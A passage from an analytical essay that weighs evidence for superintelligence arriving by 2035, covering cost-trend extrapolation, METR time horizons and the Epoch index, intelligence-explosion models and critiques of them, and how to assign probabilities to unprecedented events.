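| s = 0.24, simple formula | factor of 1.9 | factor of 14 | 5 |
| s = 0.24, fuller formula | factor of 2.6 | factor of 55 | 8 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data. For each of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, they used six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Across 6,391 forecasts, the errors grew with time much as the fuller formula predicts, and few other long-range forecasting methods have passed a comparable test. At the longest ranges, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

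The check was somewhat lenient, however, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Someone forecasting in 1970 would not have known which ones to drop. Predicting cost from production instead of time does not help much. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the law's errors are usually about as large as those of Moore's law and in the same direction.

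The formula also holds only if the trend persists. Suppose growth in the example slows from 0.5 to 0.1 a year just after the forecast. The level due in 30 years then takes 150 years to reach, an error of 120 years instead of three. A forecaster could not predict this slowdown from ten smooth years of data. Farmer and Lafond's tests include technologies whose trends changed, so their measured errors reflect some of this risk, but a forecaster who estimates $s$ from a single smooth record leaves it out.

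### METR's time horizons

The trend that AI forecasters cite most often comes from METR. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart to Moore's law and reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study it closely. The chart tracks the same measure that Cotra forecast, the time horizon, which expresses task length in human working time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

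$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the AI succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is only 30 minutes. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

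METR (2026) revised the task suite in January and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, close to the 131-day figure, for the chart before METR's November update.

By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Of the 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR's confidence interval for that model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. At one doubling every 131 days, the two ends of that interval are 16 months of progress apart. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

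METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the new results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. So the original tasks no longer suffice for the newest models, and part of any future change in the trend may come from the change in tasks.

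### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure helps show whether METR's trend is specific to its tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

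OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September. Adding 14 points a year gives about 167 for November 2026. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, about half a year ahead of that line. One record is not enough to tell whether progress has permanently sped up or one model is unusually strong. Under Farmer and Lafond's method, the next projection would still start from 174. The method calculates the slope from only the first and last points, so the slope would rise to about 17 points a year.

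An index point has no meaning outside the index, though, whereas METR's hours at least describe something a person could do.

### Benchmarks and real work

Many critics doubt that these trends describe useful work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample and that its tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them, mistakes have minor consequences, and nobody has to coordinate with anyone else. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that decided the 2025 results. Their topics were public, so a company could train its models for them, even by accident. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the chart covers only software.

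METR (2026) concedes much of this. It notes that companies can train models on anything a computer can grade, so it is hard to design computer-graded tasks that don't overestimate performance on real ones. It replies that the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, and that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels.

On an exponential trend, a gap in level amounts to only a short delay, which strengthens this reply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that horizons at 80% success are 33 times longer when derived from benchmarks than for actual research tasks at OpenAI. If that ratio stayed fixed, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days each. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. If he is right, the delay keeps growing, and a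 forecast of real work based on the benchmark's slope fails.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for a rough check. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete internal research tasks alone. The last two come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those estimates, with each time range represented by its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

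| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the measured range. Still, the result supports both sides, because the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend since 2023, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. OpenAI's agents got much better at tasks they sometimes complete, but not much more reliable on short ones. A forecast that depends on AI working for long periods without supervision should therefore not rely on the 50% trend alone.

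Some of the difference may come from how people measure. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of a project, so a task that takes them 16 hours might take an insider far less time. Naam also considers that some real tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks in a company's records were impossible for anyone, even a perfect agent could not complete more than 80% of them, and its measured 80% horizon would be a poor measure of its ability.

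Work that calls for judgment is harder to forecast. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, and a computer can't quickly check whether a research direction is promising.

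Evidence from inside Anthropic may point the other way. Newsroom America describes METR's finding there as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

### Which years to fit

METR's three doubling times come from the same chart, and the forecast depends largely on which one is used. The table shows when each rate would take the horizon from 16 hours in May 2026 to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

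| Years used | Doubling time | Growth per year | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | early 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | late 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | early 2028 |

The dates are only two years apart because the target is close. By the end of 2035, the slowest rate gives a horizon of about 2,000 working years and the fastest gives about seven billion. METR counts work as one task only if people cannot easily divide it into independent pieces. It is hard to imagine a single task that takes seven billion years, so the measure would become meaningless long before the horizon reached that length.

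Forecasters have some reason to prefer the recent, faster rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noted that the Epoch index also began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024, so METR's choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole change. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. This and other changes moved their median dates for AI that can replace a company's software engineers about a year and a half earlier.

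A short period gives a poor estimate of a growth rate. Farmer and Lafond found that errors fell as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested. With yearly data, their error formula doesn't work for three years or fewer. A forecaster who fits only the years since 2024 assumes that something lasting changed then. The arrival of reasoning models makes that plausible, but it also shows that the trend can change, and the next change could be a slowdown. It would be more honest to give some probability to both the recent rate and the longer-run rate than to choose one and report only the noise around it.

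### Chips, power and money

Supplies of chips and electricity cannot grow exponentially forever. If its power use doubled every year, a data center that draws one gigawatt today would need 1,024 gigawatts in ten years, more than twice what the United States uses on average.

The fast trend since 2024 may run into a limit sooner. *METR Time Horizons* attributes this trend largely to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced reasoning models, and expects a slowdown once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If a company triples its total computing power every year and raises the share spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years, its computing power for reinforcement learning grows 450-fold, or about 21-fold a year. After that the share can at most double, so growth falls back toward threefold a year, the rate at which total computing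 power grows.

METR has good reason not to build a ceiling into its chart. When it last explained its method, it had seen no sign of slowing, and small differences in early data produce very different ceilings, as Modis's transistor forecast illustrates. Better algorithms can also raise performance without more chips. A limit matters to a dated claim only if it takes effect before that date. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined computing power, electricity and data and judged that the obstacles to continuing the trend until 2030 were likely surmountable.

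Claim B runs five years beyond that. Someone who extends the trend to 2035 has to explain where the chips, power and money for those years will come from, or use a slower rate after 2030. If the horizon's doubling time rose from 131 to 262 days at the end of 2030, the forecast for the end of 2035 would be lower by a factor of about 125. Even the higher forecast would describe only how long a task AI can complete, and a forecaster would still need to argue that completing tasks of that length amounts to superintelligence.

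## Model the path from automated research to superintelligence

A time horizon of 2,000 hours would not show how good an AI was at biology, or whether the best programmers could still outdo it. To turn the trend into a date for superintelligence, a forecaster needs a threshold, meaning the level of the measured ability that counts as superintelligence. The forecaster also needs a model of feedback, because AI that does AI research would change the speed of the trend.

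I. J. Good described the feedback in the 1960s, in a passage that Thorstad (2024) quotes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This argument shows that each generation of machines could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would stay large. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and every later gain is half the one before, the total improvement is only about 21%, even over endless generations.

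AI already does some of the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, where AI did 1% of the research and development work on its own in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising it only at a high level. The group, which includes Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks the productivity gains are still too small to start an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

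### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra based the threshold on the human brain, estimating how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to a brain and when somebody would have that much. The estimate used "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra chips. If programmers find a way to train the same system with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, Cotra's report gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI.

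The method tolerates large errors in the threshold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only three years. But it assumes that researchers will know how to turn that much computing power into intelligence.

Cotra's report also left out the effect of AI on AI research. The researcher Tom Davidson added it in a later model, which divided the research into many tasks and let AI take them over gradually. Davidson's original settings gave a date of 2040. Chips and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

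### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project thinks trends in what AI can do now give better evidence about the threshold than comparisons with the brain do. Its December 2025 model has three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's time horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time. The forecast date therefore moves later if investment slows and earlier if AI speeds up research.

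In the second stage, AI acquires what researchers call taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company prepare more experiments, but its supply of chips limits how many it can run, so choosing them well matters more and more. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all of the research.

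The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself without human help. The AI first matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and then becomes superintelligent. The project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some scale of ability and the best human scored 160, a superintelligence would score 280.

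The speed of the third stage depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's settings, better taste alone was enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, although a growing supply of chips could still sustain progress.

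Those settings gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. If a reader thinks there is a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2032 and accepts Lifland's 60%, claim B has a probability of at least 36%. With the model's 43%, the minimum is 26%.

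The project acknowledges that only some of its settings are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. It also calls its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability very rough, which is a serious weakness for claim B because many cognitive tasks have little to do with AI research.

### What a threshold does

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's authors, cut the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The AI Futures Project says he did so because the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Getting from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the lower requirement makes the forecast date about six months earlier with the same trend.

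Even a much larger disagreement about the threshold would shift the forecast by only a few years. Kokotajlo had wondered in December whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or 10.2 doublings, which would take about three years and five months. This calculation assumes that the trend will continue throughout that period and that some horizon is long enough.

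The second assumption may be false. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in August 2026 that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If none does, no point on METR's chart would mark the milestone. This could happen if an AI could complete very long self-contained tasks but still needed people to decide what to build or to notice that the instructions were wrong.

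They therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the uplift minus one at five months. On these estimates, the uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

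The present uplift is hard to measure, and the answer depends on it:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Doublings to go | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range METR measured | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 2.7 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its own figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff probably give figures that are too high, since METR has found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The growth rate is just as uncertain. The staff surveys imply that the excess doubled about every two months, which Lifland and colleagues lengthened to 3.5 months because one recent model was unusually strong. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for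 colleagues who thought growth was slower. So the uplift method has a clearer threshold than the time-horizon method but much poorer data.

The third method extrapolates revenue. A simple version from December 2025 started with the leading AI companies earning about $20 billion a year and their revenue growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project admitted this was somewhat silly, because every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off.

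All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs and entered every threshold into the same model. Even with that shared model, their median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland was 90% confident that it would arrive by October 2070.

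### The feedback equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research feeds on itself, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to AI. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let $R$ be research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

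where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so it rises if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, which is above 1 when growth accelerates.

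Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take with $\beta$ at 0.5. The first doubling takes a year in the third column, while in the last column automation has made research ten times faster from the start.

| λ | r | Ten doublings, first takes a year | Ten doublings, research ten times faster |
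|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 13.9 years | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 years | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 years | 9 months |

In this example, the initial speed-up matters far more than whether the ratio $r$ is above or below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up and $r$ as separate inputs and adds a third, the distance to the fundamental limits of software. If software could become only 100 times more efficient, progress would stop before the seventh doubling, whatever the value of $r$. Showing that $r$ exceeds 1 is therefore not enough to show that superintelligence will come soon.

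### Estimates of the ratio

If efficiency and research effort both grew steadily over a past period, $r$ is the first growth rate divided by the second. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI efficiency grew by 0.92 log units a year and research staff by 0.86, which gives an $r$ of 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied language models and computer vision.

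| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from this evidence whether growth would accelerate. The chess estimate comes from the best data, because the developers of the open-source program Stockfish record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they ran. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than its estimates for four other fields, which have medians above 1 but each rest on a single data point. Software still looks unusual, since economists have estimated an $r$ of only about 0.3 for the American economy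 as a whole.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

Tadepalli objects that the equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, their speed will eventually limit how fast the research can go, however many AI researchers there are.

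Tadepalli estimates capability by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people, so 6.4% of the original amount remains after three doublings and about 0.01% after ten. The share never reaches zero, so no finite horizon means full automation. Progress can still accelerate, because that depends on how fast the human share shrinks. This partly answers the problem Lifland and colleagues raised in August, that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon, because an intelligence explosion might not need full automation.

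Growth accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is the more useful result. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could narrow the dispute a good deal.

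### Do experiments need more chips?

These estimates largely leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more thinking could make up for a shortage of computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, thinking was a good substitute. In the second, they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. Thinking and computing power were then needed in nearly fixed proportions, so a company with a million AI researchers and no new chips would gain very little.

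The dispute is about whether small experiments show what will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs and might learn to do it better. But some ideas that help a small system may do nothing for a large one, and they call the evidence mixed. Epoch AI adds that chips and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better chips let people try more ideas. If so, past software progress is a poor guide to how fast software would improve with a fixed stock of chips.

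Training also takes time, with the longest runs lasting three months or more, and a clever idea helps little until somebody has trained a system that uses it. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in August 2026, which made the fastest intelligence explosions less likely.

Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure how well thinking can replace computing power. AI companies could also provide better evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring these companies to report to governments and outside auditors on matters including how they divide computing power between running AI researchers and running experiments. Until such evidence is available, forecasters should give substantial probability to both of Whitfill and Wu's models.

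### titotal's objection to the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project had published an earlier model in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the plot, in which coding agents start an intelligence explosion in 2027 that leads to superintelligence by early 2028. One version of the model began with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which took 4.5 months to double the first time. In a little under half of its simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

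A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked out what this implies in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes $T_0$, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$T_0\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{T_0}{1 - 0.9} = 10\,T_0.$$

With $T_0$ at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. For example, suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. A starting horizon of 15 minutes would have to double 16.3 times, which would take 37 months. A starting horizon of 15 *nanoseconds* would have to double 52 times, but this would take just under 45 months. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the milestone by eight months, compared with more than 13 years on an ordinary exponential trend.

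(The feedback equation has the same feature whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. Nobody expects a literally infinite result, since progress would run into physical limits first.)

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data. One had steadily shrinking doublings and the other accelerated more gently. They matched the past about equally well, but the first reached infinity by 2030, when the second gave a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points at the time, so the data could not decide between them. The choice had to rest on other arguments, and titotal thought the ones on offer were weak.

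In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the project accepted the arithmetic but argued that the first doubling shouldn't stay at 4.5 months if the starting horizon is lowered. The doubling speed depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI's horizon would double more slowly and the whole curve would shift to the right. This answers the nanosecond example well but doesn't help with the two fitted curves, and the project agreed that many different futures fit the data.

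It had a better argument for expecting the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. METR measures tasks in human working time, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, while an exponential curve remains finite at every date. Lifland added that very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should require fewer new skills than extending it from one minute to two.

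If such an AI is possible, these are reasons to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but they do not show that it has begun to bend or how sharply it will. Lifland later settled on each doubling taking 8% less time than the one before, partly from personal experience of how coding projects change as they get longer. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months with 8% shrinkage and after 90 months with 5%. METR (2026) found that changing this setting alone in the newer model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and doubted that time horizons are defined well enough to determine the right value. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an alternative that leaves out shrinking doubling times.

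Another of titotal's tests exposed a programming error. When run backward, the model implied that AI research in 2022 had gone only a little over half as fast as in 2025, which contradicted the forecasters' belief that AI tools had so far helped only slightly. The code was meant to interpolate the *extra* speed that AI provides, but it interpolated the total. Halfway to the milestone, it made research 3.1 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.9. Correcting this made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together, including some from a second critic, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029.

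The project deserves credit for publishing its code and paying the people who found the mistakes. But its first published range was too narrow because it didn't allow enough for errors in the model itself, and readers should widen the range of any new model for the same reason.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that growth of any kind is likely to keep accelerating for long. He first argues that people who predict accelerating growth bear the burden of proof, because such growth is rare and usually ends. In 1960, a well-known model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

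Several of Thorstad's reasons concern the research itself. Ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept pace with Moore's law only by spending vastly more. Bottlenecks also limit what automation can achieve. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Factories, materials and energy impose further limits.

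In the feedback equation, $\beta$ measures the difficulty of finding ideas, so this difficulty prevents acceleration only if $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$. Estimates of $r$ are scattered around 1 and don't clearly favor either side. The bottleneck argument is strong if the slow tenth stays a tenth. Tadepalli's model shows that the argument could fail if the slow part keeps shrinking as AI learns to do more of it.

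Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in ability, for example in chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, neither side can settle the argument by pointing to the shape of the curve.

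Thorstad is more convincing about the philosophers who defended the intelligence explosion. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers always produce at least proportionately more intelligent machines, and gave the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than the average person and helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the proportion will hold through many generations of machines. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described plausible ways to improve an early human-level AI, such as training it on more data, but Thorstad finds nothing in them to show that the gains would continue for long.

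Claim B requires much less than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. Chalmers had in mind a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The AI Futures Project requires only that AI lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a short period of rapid self-improvement credible. Even if every doubling takes longer than the last, AI could reach the project's threshold by 2035, provided that automation speeds up research enough at the start and chip supply doesn't hold it back.

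## Put a probability on an event with no precedent

Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence will follow an Automated Coder within three years. He based that number partly on a model and partly on a guess about what the model leaves out. Nobody can check it by counting earlier cases, because there are none. Most probabilities for claim B have the same problem, so readers should ask where each one came from.

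### Where probabilities come from

The most familiar source of a probability is a frequency. If 5,000 of a city's 100,000 drivers had an accident last year, an insurer can estimate that a new driver has a 5% chance of having one next year. The 100,000 drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the starting probability. Choosing a different class may change the estimate. If drivers under 25 had accidents at twice the average rate, the insurer would estimate a 10% chance for a 22-year-old.

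Tetlock thinks even events that look unique belong to some reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote his example of Greece, which seemed close to leaving the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but forecasters could still count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

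A probability can also come from a tested model. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to estimate how often the large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

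The remaining source is personal judgment, where someone weighs mixed evidence and estimates a probability without a formula. Others may reasonably trust the estimate if that person has a good record on similar questions.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of these sources gives a usable probability that AI will cause human extinction. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The available models assume that an AI needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

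Without a precedent, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in such tournaments. A good record on other questions may not make someone's forecast of an unprecedented event much more reliable. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it, because being good at predicting elections is little evidence of being able to predict an alien landing.

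Overstating a tiny risk also barely worsens a forecaster's score. Giving 1% to an event whose true chance is one in a million worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, they would need on the order of a trillion questions before the better forecaster was 95% likely to have the better score.

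Fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones, because most of the luck then cancels out. About 80,000 questions would be enough, including roughly 800 about events with less than a 1% chance. This is still far more than anyone could ask about catastrophes. But the problem applies only to very small probabilities. If one forecaster regularly said 5% where another said 50%, a few dozen questions would usually show who was closer.

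So the argument is strong against a precise probability of extinction, which is a consequence claim, and weaker against claim B. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable, since a forecaster can build a record on earlier milestones, but they worry about vague or diluted definitions. A forecast from more than 1,300 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought an exam result meant little for policy.

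### The reply that decisions imply probabilities

Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on preparations that would save $100 billion if superintelligence exists by the end of 2035, and nothing otherwise. On average, the spending pays for itself if claim B has a probability above 10%. A government that cares only about average cost and declines to spend is acting as if the probability were lower. Every decision contains an implicit forecast, as de Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Officials who don't state their probability still rely on it, but nobody else can criticize it.

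*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let us track who has been right about AI progress. We can also use them alongside scenarios.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave this reply a theoretical basis in 1926 by treating degrees of belief as betting prices. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if claim B is true and another pays $1 if it is false. Someone who values them at 40 cents and 70 cents will pay $1.10 for the pair and is certain to get back only $1. To avoid a certain loss, the two prices must add up to $1, just as the probabilities that B is true and that it is false must add up to 1. This tests only whether beliefs are consistent, so a person who gives B a probability of 1% and a person who gives it 90% can both pass.

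Narayanan and Kapoor reply persuasively that a government owes an explanation to the people its policies burden. They don't object to companies acting on a hunch, but a ban on releasing open AI models would impose losses on people who may reasonably reject the hunch behind it. The fact that every policy implies some probability does not justify a particular one. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commented on the essay that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also made an implicit forecast themselves when they wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

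### Davidson's semi-informative prior

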